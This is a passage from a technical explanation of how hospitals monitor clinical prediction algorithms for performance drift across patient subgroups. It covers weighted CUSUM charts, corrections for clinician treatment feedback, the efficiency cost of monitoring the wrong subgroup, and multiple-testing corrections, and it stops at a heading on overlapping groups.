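Without the weights $w_{kv}$, the largest group would determine the limit for every group. In the same example, the NPV sum for all patients typically differs from its expected value by about 8 over 1,000 discharges. The sum for dialysis patients differs by only about 2.4, because nine patients in ten add nothing to it. A limit of 20 would suit the larger sum. But if the dialysis patients' NPV fell ten points to 82%, eight points below their 90% threshold, their sum would take about 3,100 discharges to reach 20.

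Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues set each weight to one divided by the standard deviation of a single patient's contribution before any change. This gives all the sums about the same scatter. The limit of 20 for the overall sum then corresponds to about 6.3 for the dialysis sum, which reaches that level after about 1,000 discharges.

### Why "all patients" stays on the list

The study's chart covered three groups: all patients, one named group, and everyone outside that group. Including all patients matters because a chart of small groups alone would be slow to detect a general failure, such as a faulty update. If NPV falls by the same amount for everybody, the weighted sum for all patients climbs about three times as fast as the sum for a group that makes up 10% of them.

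The overall sum is also a fallback when no named group matches the affected patients. If half of them are on dialysis and half are not, only the overall sum includes them all. A sum for everyone outside the named group catches a fall there that an improvement inside the named group would offset in the overall sum. Adding these two sums raises the control limit a little, but less than adding two unrelated groups would, because the sums share most of their patients.

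### When clinicians act on the prediction

Follow-up prevents some of the returns that the algorithm predicts, so the outcomes of treated patients do not show what its PPV would be without follow-up. Restricting the chart to untreated patients does not remove the bias, because clinicians do not choose at random whom to treat. The following invented figures are for 200 flagged patients, half at higher risk and half at lower risk.

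| | Higher risk | Lower risk | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would return without follow-up | 40 | 20 | 60 (30%) |
| Sent home without follow-up | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, returned | 4 | 10 | 14 (23%) |
| Weight for each (1 ÷ probability of no follow-up) | 10 | 2 | |
| Weighted returns | 40 | 20 | 60 (30%) |

The algorithm's true PPV without follow-up is 30%. A naive chart would use 14 out of 60, or 23%, which is below the 28% threshold, so it would move towards a false alarm. Dividing by $p_i$ gives the correct 30%, because each of the ten higher-risk patients sent home represents ten similar patients.

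The correction depends on knowing the probabilities. If the hospital assigns follow-up by lottery, it knows them by design. Otherwise it has to estimate them during a period in which clinicians already use the algorithm and the hospital only records whom they treat. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues call this a pre-monitoring study. Clinicians' trust in the algorithm may change, so the hospital also has to keep monitoring whom they treat.

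It also depends on clinicians basing their decisions only on what the record contains, an assumption known as conditional exchangeability. If a nurse books follow-up for patients who live alone and nobody records this, the patients sent home are safer than their records suggest, and the weights cannot correct for it. The weights also don't address other kinds of feedback. For example, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient whom the algorithm earlier rated high-risk, which would make the algorithm look better than it is.

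### Groups that are almost always treated alike

Inverse weighting needs some patients of every kind to receive each treatment, a condition called positivity. It becomes very costly well before the condition fails outright. For a PPV of 30%, the formula above gives these figures:

| Share of flagged patients sent home without follow-up | Weight | Flagged patients needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
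| 100% | 1 | 1 × |
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 × |
| 10% | 10 | 14 × |
| 1% | 100 | 142 × |

The chart would also work poorly in the last row. Each flagged patient adds 0.28 to the sum, except one who goes home and returns, who lowers it by nearly 100. That happens about once in 333 flagged patients, and between such returns the sum climbs to around 90 on average although nothing is wrong. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show more generally that near-violations of positivity can raise the false-alarm rate even when the hospital knows the exact weights.

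If clinicians book follow-up for every dialysis patient, no data can show how well the algorithm predicts these patients' risk without follow-up. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest giving such a group a low weight or removing it from the chart. This keeps the group's noise from affecting the monitoring of other groups, but the hospital then stops monitoring those predictions for dialysis patients.

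Hospitals often assign readmission programmes by a fixed rule, such as a score above 10 on the LACE readmission index (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025, *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*). Inverse weighting is then impossible, because every patient above the line gets the programme. Pausing the programme would give clean data but leave its staff without work. Chen and colleagues prefer a randomised trial, which keeps the staff busy and gives an untreated control arm. They also use the treated arm by estimating each treated patient's risk without the programme and reweighting accordingly. On synthetic and real data, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using the control arm alone. They tested the method for choosing a model at one point in time, not for monitoring.

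*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that ethical and practical limits on leaving groups of patients untreated lead hospitals to look for other sources of feedback. It describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, compares them with the output of imaging software, and passes disagreements to staff. This suits software that reads images, because later treatment does not change what the scan showed. It would not help with software that predicts readmission, and the extracted diagnoses can be wrong.

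### A chart without treatment weights

The chart for the over-confidence criterion avoids the weights by asking less of the data:

$$\hat C(t) = \max_{k,\tau}\; w_k\,\big(e_\tau + e_{\tau+1} + \dots + e_t\big), \qquad e_i = \hat s_i\big(\hat f_i(X_i,A_i) - Y_i\big) - \delta.$$

Here $A_i$ is the treatment patient $i$ received, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient returned and 0 if not. Patients outside group $k$ again contribute 0.

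The monitor compares each patient's outcome with the risk the algorithm predicted for the treatment that patient received, so it doesn't need to estimate what would have happened under the other treatment. If the algorithm is within tolerance for every kind of patient under both treatments, each term in the monitor's sum is zero or negative on average, so the sum does not drift upwards, whatever the mix of patients and treatments.

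Suppose the algorithm correctly predicts that, without follow-up, the higher-risk patients among the 200 flagged have a 40% risk of returning and the lower-risk patients have a 20% risk. If clinicians send home ten higher-risk and 50 lower-risk patients, the predicted numbers of returns are four and ten, and in this example those numbers occur. Predicted and actual returns would still match, on average, if clinicians sent home one higher-risk patient instead of ten. The hospital doesn't need to estimate the treatment probabilities or run a study before monitoring, and the probabilities may change over time. Conditional exchangeability is still necessary when clinicians choose the treatment.

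The criterion covers every kind of patient, but the chart still needs a list of groups $S_k$. It also cannot detect failures in the predictions for treatments that a group never receives. If every dialysis patient gets follow-up, the chart checks only the predictions made for follow-up in that group. In Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues' simulations, it was still the most powerful of the charts that allow for feedback.

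Feng, Gossmann and colleagues studied how much clinicians' trust in an algorithm delays the detection of changes in risk when a chart uses only untreated patients. In one simulation, the risks changed most for high-risk patients, and clinicians treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below. Detection took much longer than when clinicians ignored the algorithm, because most of the affected patients were treated and therefore excluded from the chart. When risks changed symmetrically for low-risk and high-risk patients, trust made little difference.

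They also show that a weaker assumption can replace conditional exchangeability. Suppose patients rated at 20% who go home without follow-up really return 15% of the time, because clinicians can tell who has help at home. If that five-point gap stays constant, a rise from 15% to 20% still signals a change. In the worst case they simulated, clinicians changed their habits just as the degradation began, and power dropped by 30%.

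Their test on hospital data used a registry of 2,434 patients and an algorithm that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the algorithm on operations up to May 2019, used 200 patients as the baseline, and began monitoring in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, after the chart had started to climb in May. The anesthesia department had changed its medication practice around then, and the pandemic had changed which patients came for surgery, so a real shift is plausible. But they had set the false-alarm probability at 20%, so one alarm is modest evidence of a shift. They did not track any patient groups separately.

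### Two monitors that tracked groups

Published monitors that include patient groups tend to use simpler rules. George, Ellis and colleagues (2023) ran one on live data at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, for their algorithm that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit the emergency department within 30 days (*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*). Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) built one for software that reads mammograms and tested it on simulated sequences of archived images (*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*).

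| | George and colleagues | Kundu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 14,465 live predictions over 77 days | 200 batches of 1,000 resampled images |
| Groups | sex, race, ethnicity, cancer department | age, race, breast density, scanner, image view, clinic site |
| Figure tracked | each group's AUC, weekly | one overall sensitivity per batch |
| Alarm rule | AUC 0.10 below its starting value, or below four-fifths of another group's | CUSUM more than 4 standard deviations from zero |
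| False-alarm rate set in advance | none | none |

George and colleagues hid the predictions from clinicians, so they could not affect treatment. Any breach of a limit triggered an automatic alert, and two consecutive weeks of breaches led to an investigation. Overall AUC fell from 0.80 in testing to 0.76 in live use. For Hispanic or Latino patients it fell from 0.81 to 0.71, exactly the limit. The 95% confidence interval for the live figure is 0.66 to 0.76, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that this group really did worse than the others, because its fall was the largest of eleven group results and every AUC has its own error. George and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance stayed stable across groups, at 0.74 to 0.82. That range leaves out both this group and the breast cancer patients, whose AUC was 0.73.

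The limit did not control false alarms in the smaller groups. Hispanic or Latino patients accounted for about 170 predictions a week, of which roughly 12 preceded an emergency visit. With so few events, the weekly scatter of the AUC is about 0.08 by a standard approximation, and an unchanged algorithm would breach the limit about one week in ten. Asian patients had about four events a week, and their AUC would breach the limit about one week in four. Requiring a breach in two consecutive weeks helps, but over eleven weeks the chance of a needless investigation is still about 8% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 40% for Asian patients, compared with close to zero for all patients together. To keep the false-alarm rate fixed, the limit would have to be wider for smaller groups.

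The four-fifths rule comes from US guidance on fair hiring, where it compares selection rates. It is lenient when applied to AUC. The best group scored 0.82, so another group could fall to 0.66 without breaching the rule. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a group that fell from 0.81 to 0.66 would have lost about half of the algorithm's advantage over chance.

The team did find one fault, but through a different check. In May 2022 the number of predictions dropped sharply and the distribution of the input data shifted because of an outage in the feeds from the record system. George and colleagues expect AUC to stop working as a monitor once clinicians see the predictions, because successful care will prevent visits that the algorithm predicted.

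Kundu and colleagues first measured their software's performance in each group and found that it was weaker in some, with lower sensitivity for women over 80, for example. They then resampled images into batches and, after batch 100, raised the share of a weak group by 30 percentage points. Images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, for example, went from under 1% of a batch to about 31%. The chart tracked overall sensitivity.

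This detects when more patients come from a group the software already serves badly. It does not test whether the software gets worse for a group, because its performance for each woman did not change. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women had 67 of the 7,346 mammograms that doctors rated suspicious or worse. If the software began to miss all of those, overall sensitivity would fall by less than one percentage point, and a chart of it would be very unlikely to show the drop.

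Its false-alarm rate is also hard to judge. Kundu and colleagues chose the reference value from eleven candidates using simulations in which they knew when the shift began, which a hospital would not know. They counted one false alarm in the 100 normal batches of the Pacific Islander simulation and four in the over-80 simulation, with delays of one and two batches. The settings were the same and the normal batches came from almost the same mix of images, so the difference is probably mostly luck. At 1,000 images a week, four false alarms in 100 batches would mean about two a year per chart.

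## What happens when the degradation does not match the chosen groups?

The groups in a monitoring plan are a guess about whom the algorithm will fail. In the running example, the algorithm's error rate rises by ten points among dialysis patients, who make up a tenth of all patients. A hospital that named them in its plan would detect the rise about ten times as fast as one that tracked only the overall error rate. But the plan might have named patients over 70 instead, a group that includes only some of the dialysis patients.

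### The cost of a mismatch

Let $s$ be the prevalence of the monitored group, $a$ the share of patients who are affected, and $o$ the overlap, meaning the share of all patients who belong to both. A fraction $o/s$ of the monitored group is affected. If the error rate of affected patients rises by $d$, the average in the monitored group therefore rises by $d \times o/s$. Putting that into the sample-size formula from the dilution argument, and dividing by $s$ because only that share of patients belongs to the group, gives the number of patients the hospital must see:

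$$n_{\text{monitored}} = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{s\,(d\,o/s)^2} = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}\cdot\frac{s}{o^2}.$$

A monitor of exactly the affected group needs the same expression with $1/a$ in place of $s/o^2$. The efficiency of the mismatched monitor is the ratio of the two:

$$E = \frac{n_{\text{exact}}}{n_{\text{monitored}}} = \frac{o^2}{s\,a} = \frac{o}{a}\times\frac{o}{s}.$$

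An efficiency of 0.25 means that the hospital needs four times as many patients as it would with the right group. The last form of the equation multiplies the share of affected patients whom the monitored group captures ($o/a$) by the share of the monitored group that is affected ($o/s$). Too narrow a group lowers the first share, and too broad a group lowers the second. The formula is symmetric in $s$ and $a$, so a monitored group half the size of the affected group and wholly inside it has an efficiency of 0.5, as does one that is twice the size and contains all of it.

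The same quantity appears in other fields. *Comparison of robust tests for genetic association using case-control studies* gives a general rule that when a test built for one pattern is used but another is true, the test's efficiency is the squared correlation between the test statistics for the two patterns. Totals for two patient groups are correlated only through the patients they share, and that correlation is $o/\sqrt{sa}$, whose square is $E$. *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand, 2010) uses $o/\sqrt{sa}$ to measure how closely two clusters of sensors match.

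### Six ways to watch for the same failure

The table applies the formula to the dialysis example, with 100 outcomes a week. The groups and their overlaps are invented.

| Group the hospital monitors | Prevalence | Dialysis patients captured | Rise in the group's error rate | Efficiency | Weeks to 80% power | Chance of an alarm at week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patients (exact match) | 10% | all | 10 points | 1 | 8 | 80% |
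| Patients of the kidney clinic | 10% | half | 5 points | 0.25 | 32 | 34% |
| Patients with any chronic illness | 50% | all | 2 points | 0.2 | 39 | 30% |
| All patients | 100% | all | 1 point | 0.1 | 79 | 20% |
| Patients over 70 | 40% | half | 1.25 points | 0.06 | 126 | 15% |
| Patients with normal kidney tests | any | none | 0 | 0 | never | 5% |

The kidney clinic and the chronic illness group work about equally well as monitoring groups, for different reasons. The clinic treats only half of the affected patients, but half of its patients are on dialysis. The chronic illness group includes everyone affected, but mixed with four times as many unaffected patients. Monitoring either group takes four to five times as long to detect the degradation as monitoring exactly the affected patients, but less than half as long as overall monitoring.

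Monitoring patients over 70 is worse than monitoring all patients together. The over-70 group includes 40% of all patients and 50% of those on dialysis, so its error rate rises slightly more than the overall rate. But the hospital gets only 40 outcomes a week from this group, compared with 100 from all patients, and the larger rise doesn't make up for the smaller sample.

If the hospital monitors only patients with normal kidney tests, it will never detect the failure. It still has a 5% chance of an alarm, but any alarm would be false. A long record without alarms in a named group can therefore falsely reassure the hospital.

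### When a named group beats the overall figure

For overall monitoring, $s = 1$ and $o = a$, so its efficiency is simply $a$. A named group does better only if $o^2/(sa) > a$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{o}{a} > \sqrt{s}.$$

The group's share of the affected patients must exceed the square root of its share of all patients. A group that holds 5% of patients must include more than about 22% of those affected, a 10% group 32%, a 25% group 50%, and a 50% group 71%. The rule does not depend on the size of the affected group or the size of the fall, which is convenient because the hospital knows neither in advance.

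If the monitored group has nothing to do with the failure, it contains a share of the affected patients equal to its own prevalence, $s$. That is always below the $\sqrt{s}$ needed to match overall monitoring, so detection takes $1/s$ times as long. Monitoring only women, who are half of all patients, would take twice as long as overall monitoring to detect a failure that affects men and women equally.

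A hospital's chart can keep a running sum for all patients alongside the sums for named groups, as the chart in the readmission study does. If the hospital then names the wrong group, it loses the advantage of subgroup monitoring but is no worse off than with no groups, apart from a somewhat higher control limit. A sum for everyone outside the named group adds a little more protection. If the named group makes up 10% of patients and contains nobody affected, the sum for the other 90% has an efficiency of 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the overall sum.

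### What the formula leaves out

The formula relies on the same assumptions as the dilution argument, including that performance falls equally for every affected patient and does not change for anyone else. For PPV, the three shares must be shares of flagged patients, and for NPV, shares of unflagged patients. A tolerance and errors in the records both make a mismatch a bigger problem than the table suggests.

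With a tolerance of two points, the monitor responds only to the part of the rise above two points. For the kidney clinic's patients, that is three of the five points, and detection takes 88 weeks. A monitor of dialysis patients alone, with the same tolerance, takes 12 weeks. The chronic illness group's average rise is exactly two points, so the hospital would count it as acceptable however long it waited. It would also accept the average rises among the over-70s and among all patients.

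With a tolerance, it is also better for a group to be too narrow than too broad. In the earlier example, one monitored group was half the size of the affected group and lay inside it, while another was twice the size and contained it. Without a tolerance, both had an efficiency of 0.5. With a two-point tolerance and a ten-point rise, the narrow group stays at 0.5 because everyone in it has the full rise, and the broad group drops to 0.28.

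Errors in the records can create a mismatch even when the hospital names the right group. Suppose it identifies dialysis patients by a billing code that 80% of them have and 5% of other patients have by mistake. If 10% of patients are on dialysis, the coded group has an efficiency of 0.51, so the hospital needs about twice as many patients as it would with perfect records. If only 1% are on dialysis, the efficiency falls to 0.11, because most patients with the code are not on dialysis.

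Drug trials can have the same problem when they enrol only patients who test positive for a particular molecular target. Tsai, Lee and Liu (2016), in *Addressing Loss of Efficiency Due to Misclassification Error in Enriched Clinical Trials*, point out that the PPV of such a test can be quite low when the disease is rare, so some enrolled patients lack the target. The review *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* describes simulations by Simon and Maitournam in which the efficiency of these trials depended on how common the target was and how accurately the test identified it. Targeted trials could need far fewer participants but had to screen more people to find them. Similarly, monitoring a small group requires few outcomes, but they take a long time to collect.

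### How close is close enough?

A hospital could try to write a list on which every plausible affected group has a near match. Arias-Castro and colleagues do this for networks of sensors, where the aim is to detect a cluster of sensors with raised readings without knowing which. Instead of testing every possible cluster, they test a shorter list chosen so that each possible cluster lies within a set distance of one on the list. Their distance between two groups is

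$$\delta = \sqrt{2\left(1 - \frac{o}{\sqrt{sa}}\right)},$$

which is 0 for identical groups and $\sqrt 2$ for groups with no members in common. *Learning Patterns for Detection with Multiscale Scan Statistics* (2018) shows that a match within distance $\varepsilon$ keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ of the signal. At a distance of 0.5 that is 87.5% of the signal and, after squaring, 77% of the efficiency.

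If a hospital is willing to wait up to twice as long as it would with a perfect match, $o/\sqrt{sa}$ must be at least 0.71. For two groups of equal size, that means sharing 71% of their members, so a near miss adds fairly little delay. Arias-Castro and colleagues look for clusters of sensors. Because sensors have positions, these clusters have regular shapes or follow connections in the network, which keeps the list of clusters to check manageable. Patients differ in age, illness, medication, ward and the habits of whoever filled in the record, and they have no comparable positions that would require an affected group to form a regular cluster.

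### Failures that the usual categories miss

Singh and colleagues studied a readmission algorithm that failed for a group few monitoring plans would have named. They took an algorithm trained on data from an academic hospital and applied it to 6,515 patients at a safety-net hospital, which cares for many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy was 6.1% lower on average. Their statistical test picked out a group of 41.8% of the patients, for whom accuracy was 15.4% lower. That is enough to account for the whole average drop (0.418 × 15.4% ≈ 6.4%), so the other patients taken together did no worse than before. The variable that contributed most was the number of earlier emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the same test no longer found a significant drop.

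The comparison is between two hospitals, but a software update could cause the same fault within one. If that hospital monitored men and women separately, and emergency visits were equally common among both, each group's chart would have an efficiency of 0.21. Overall monitoring would have an efficiency of 0.42, because the affected group is so large.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) created a mismatch on purpose in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They trained models to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays after adding two artificial marks to the images, a hospital tag in one corner and a set of bright vertical lines. Depending on the run, each mark appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of images with the disease and on a correspondingly smaller share of healthy ones, so the models could learn to rely on the marks. In the test set, each mark appeared on half of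 the images with the disease and half of those without it. The researchers then treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as an unrecorded one.

Splitting the test images by the lines revealed a gap in accuracy that grew as the training data became more biased, but it missed a much larger gap caused by the tag. By the formula, this happened because the two marks were independent. The images with lines and the images without them each contained half of the images that the tag had caused the model to misread.

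In real data nobody knows the true affected group, so the evidence is less direct. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes. The model's accuracy was 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women, and it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race, body mass index and X-ray view. Across 15 groups that a clustering program formed from the images and the model's predictions, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. The recorded attributes most closely related to these clusters described how staff had taken the X-ray, for example from the front or the side. Demographic attributes mattered less, and the paper lists at least part of the explanation as unknown for seven of the 15 clusters.

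That range is wide partly because of the method. In the cluster with 0.61 accuracy, the model called almost every image positive, and 61% of the images did show an enlarged heart. Because the program could see the model's predictions, it could group doubtful positive calls together, and any model that makes false positive calls would have such a group. The result is better evidence that recorded attributes explain the errors poorly than that a particular kind of patient is at risk. It also describes gaps at one point in time, and the algorithm may fail for different patients next year.

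### A simulation with a misspecified group

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how a mismatch affects a monitor over time, using simulated patients and the three criteria for the readmission algorithm. Each patient has two characteristics, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The log-odds of returning to hospital are $-0.5x_1 - x_2$ without follow-up and $0.5 + 0.5x_1 + x_2$ with it. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, on 5,000 patients whose treatment they had assigned at random. They then kept the algorithm fixed.

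They monitored 4,000 further patients. At patient 500 the true risks shifted suddenly while the algorithm stayed the same. Every chart allowed a two-point tolerance and had a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The twelve settings combined three choices:

- The shift affected everyone, or a known group with a stated prevalence of 40%, or a misspecified group with a stated prevalence of 35%.
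- Risks changed by 10 points or by 20.
- The change applied to patients' risk without follow-up, or to their risk with it.

The charts for the group criterion and the over-confidence criterion each tracked all patients, the known group, and everyone outside the known group. None tracked the misspecified group, so in those four settings the charts had to detect the shift through groups that did not match it exactly.

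The researchers ran the charts on two kinds of data. In the observational data, clinicians follow the algorithm closely. In the interventional data, a lottery weighted towards the algorithm's advice assigns treatment. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% without follow-up and 87% with it has about a 2% chance of getting follow-up in the observational data and a 21% chance in the interventional data. The researchers also ran a naive chart, which ignored the effect of treatment on outcomes.

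Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues report the results as curves of the share of runs with an alarm by each time point, and their text ranks the charts without giving power figures:

- Among the charts that correct for treatment, the one for the over-confidence criterion was consistently the most powerful. Its lead tended to be larger when the shift was smaller or affected fewer patients.
- The ranking of the average criterion and the group criterion alternated, depending on how widespread the shift was and on whether it lay within the known group.
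- The naive chart was erratic. It was the fastest when the shift affected everyone, largely because its PPV had already dropped when clinicians began acting on the predictions. In other settings it could be among the slowest.
- Random assignment sped up detection when the shift concerned risk with follow-up and slowed it when the shift concerned risk without follow-up, because more patients went without follow-up in the observational data. It made little difference to the over-confidence chart.

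The researchers also ran all twelve settings with a gradual shift, and checked that false alarms stayed under control when nothing changed.

The overlap formula predicts this alternating ranking. When a shift affects everyone, a group chart has no advantage and needs a higher control limit because it tracks extra sums. When the shift coincides with the named group, the group chart performs far better. The misspecified settings should fall in between, depending on how bad the mismatch is.

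### How bad was the mismatch?

In the published definitions, the known group consists of patients with $x_1$ between −1 and 2 and $x_2$ between −2.5 and 2.5. The misspecified group consists of patients with both characteristics between −1.5 and 1.5, so it lies inside the known group except for patients whose $x_1$ is between −1.5 and −1.

With a variance of 4, the known group makes up 42% of patients and the misspecified group 30%, rather than the stated 35%. The two groups overlap in 25% of patients, so the known group captures 85% of the affected patients. This is well above $\sqrt{0.42}$, or 65%, so the known group easily passes the square-root rule. A smaller variance that brought the misspecified group up to 35% would raise the known group to 48%, well above the stated 40%, and the captured share would still be about 85%.

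The next table gives the efficiency of each of the three monitored groups, calculated from these definitions. The last two rows are not in the study and show worse mismatches that are possible with the same simulated patients.

| Who is affected | Share of all patients | Captured by the known group | Efficiency: known group | Efficiency: everyone outside it | Efficiency: all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
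| Everyone | 100% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |
| The known group | 42% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| The misspecified group | 30% | 85% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Patients with $x_2$ above 1 | 31% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Patients with $x_1$ above 2 | 16% | 0% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the study's misspecified settings, then, monitoring the known group was still about 1.7 times as efficient as overall monitoring, even though it was the wrong group. The two-point tolerance widens the difference. A 10-point shift raises the average error by about six points in the known group and three points overall, which leaves four points and one point above the tolerance. The efficiencies are then about 0.36 and 0.05. These figures ignore the weighting for treatment and the higher limit for extra sums, so they are only a rough guide to the curves. But they suggest that the groups in the four misspecified settings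 were nearly right, and that good results there would be weak evidence about a monitor whose groups were badly chosen.

If the shift had instead affected patients with $x_2$ above 1, a group almost the same size as the misspecified one, monitoring the known group would have been less than a third as efficient as monitoring all patients. None of the three sums would have done better than the overall figure, and including the other two would have raised the chart's limit.

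### A shift that suits the winning chart

The over-confidence chart also came first in the misspecified settings. It used the same three groups as the group chart, so its groups overlapped no better with the affected patients. Its lead must come from how it measures performance, and the simulated shift favoured that measure.

The main text of Feng and colleagues' paper describes the shift as an increase in risk, but the formula in the appendix adds 10 or 20 percentage points to true risks below 50% and subtracts the same amount from those above 50%. With a 10-point shift, a patient with a 20% risk now has a 30% risk, and one with an 80% risk now has a 70% risk. An algorithm that was well calibrated before the shift and still predicts 20% and 80% is now too extreme in both cases, which is what the over-confidence criterion measures. Nearly every affected patient therefore increases the same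 sum.

The shift also lowers PPV and NPV, so the other charts had a change to detect. But they split the evidence between two sums, one for predicted returns and one for predicted non-returns, and the treatment weights add noise. The researchers set the control limits for all the charts under the stricter over-confidence criterion, which made the charts for the average and group criteria more sensitive than they would otherwise have been. The over-confidence chart still performed best, so the choice of limits does not explain its advantage.

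A fall in risk among patients with moderate predictions could reverse the ranking. Suppose a hospital flags patients at a predicted risk of 30%, and a new medication lowers their true risk to 20%. PPV would drop from 30% to 20%, moving its chart towards an alarm. The over-confidence chart would move away from an alarm, by about 0.12 per patient, because the predicted risk is now closer to 50% than the true risk is. The simulation had few such cases because its patients are much sicker than those in a real readmission programme. Half of the simulated patients would return without follow-up, and about 57% would if everyone received it, whereas 12.4% returned in the invented hospital at the start. The formula also implies that a follow-up appointment raises the risk of return for 54% of the simulated patients, which no hospital would expect.

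### What a harsher test would need

The simulation code is public, so other researchers could use it to run a harder version. The most informative change would be to vary the overlap in steps, from a perfect match down to none, while keeping the size of the affected group constant. The square-root rule predicts that the group chart should lose its lead over the average chart when the known group contains about 65% of the affected patients, or a little more after accounting for the chart's extra sums. The tolerance would lower this percentage. The published settings include only one mismatch, at 85%, so they cannot show where the group chart loses its lead.

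The affected group should also be smaller, because at 30% of patients overall monitoring is already fairly efficient, which limits how much named groups can help. If 5% of patients were affected, overall monitoring would have an efficiency of 0.05. A known group that captured 85% of them would have an efficiency of only 0.09, because it would still contain 42% of all patients. Both charts would probably miss a 10-point shift, which would raise the average error in the known group by only one point, half the tolerance. To detect it, the plan would need a smaller group that happened to contain most of the affected patients.

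A fair comparison of the criteria needs shifts in several directions: a rise in everyone's risk, a fall among patients with moderate predictions and, for reference, the shift towards 50%. It also needs average risks like those of real patients. The hospital should have to estimate the treatment probabilities from limited data, because the researchers assumed that it knew them almost exactly.

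## How much does it cost to watch many groups at once?

A longer list of groups makes it more likely that one of them closely matches the affected patients, but every extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a hospital tests twenty groups that share no patients, each with a Type I error rate of 5%, and the algorithm has not degraded for anyone. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 groups it is 99.4%. Overlap between the groups lowers these figures, but rarely enough to ignore them.

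A multiplicity correction makes each test stricter, which brings the combined chance of a false alarm back down. Stricter tests also take longer to detect a real fall in performance, so adding groups to the list delays detection.

### The corrections and what they guarantee

The usual corrections work on p-values. A group's p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the algorithm's performance for that group has not degraded.

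The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With twenty groups and a 5% limit, an alarm needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% however the groups overlap.

The Holm correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If the first alarm is real, only nineteen groups could still give a false one, so the second limit can be slightly looser. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni.

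The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Its limit for the group in position $r$ is 5% × $r$/20. It raises alarms for the last group whose p-value meets its limit and for every group before it. The table applies all three to invented results in which the other sixteen p-values are above 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
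|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| Alarms | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The second Holm limit is 0.00263 before rounding, so the second group just meets it.

Benjamini–Hochberg raises the most alarms because its guarantee is weaker. A hospital using Bonferroni or Holm has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, while one using Benjamini–Hochberg accepts that about one alarm in twenty may be false. This guarantee also requires the groups' results to be independent or to tend to move together. It can also mislead when groups overlap. If nine nested groups all contain the same dialysis patients, a single real fault can produce nine true alarms, which loosen the limit for raising an alarm in an unrelated tenth group.

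Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg all set the same limit for the smallest p-value. So when only one group has degraded, which is the case subgroup monitoring is mainly for, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg detect it no sooner than Bonferroni.

### The price in patients

The sample-size formula from the dilution argument also shows how much data is needed to watch $K$ groups at once, if the 5% in $z_\alpha$ is replaced with 5%/$K$. The table applies this to the dialysis example, again with 100 outcomes a week.

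| Groups tested | Limit (standard deviations) | Dialysis patients needed | Patients the hospital must see | Weeks | Patients if any two groups share half their members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 79 | 790 | 8 | |
| 10 | 2.58 | 149 | 1,490 | 15 | 1,380 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 218 | 2,180 | 22 | 1,930 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 286 | 2,860 | 29 | 2,440 |
| Overall monitoring only | 1.64 | | 7,900 | 79 | |

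Each tenfold increase in the number of groups adds about 700 patients to the number needed to detect the fault. The increase is this small because the tail of the bell curve thins out fast, so a small rise in the limit makes false alarms much rarer. The same logarithmic growth applies to groups that a program learns from data. Even with 1,000 groups, the hospital detects the fault in well under half the time that overall monitoring takes.

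Because of the delay, a hospital testing ten groups makes about seven more wrong predictions about dialysis patients before the alarm than one testing only that group. With 1,000 groups it makes about 21 more, and with overall monitoring about 71 more.

The normal curve is unreliable this far into its tail. Among 286 patients with a true error rate of 15%, the number of errors exceeds a limit of 3.89 standard deviations more than twice as often as the curve predicts. A hospital monitoring many groups should therefore calculate its limits from the exact distribution or by simulation.

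### Limits for groups that overlap

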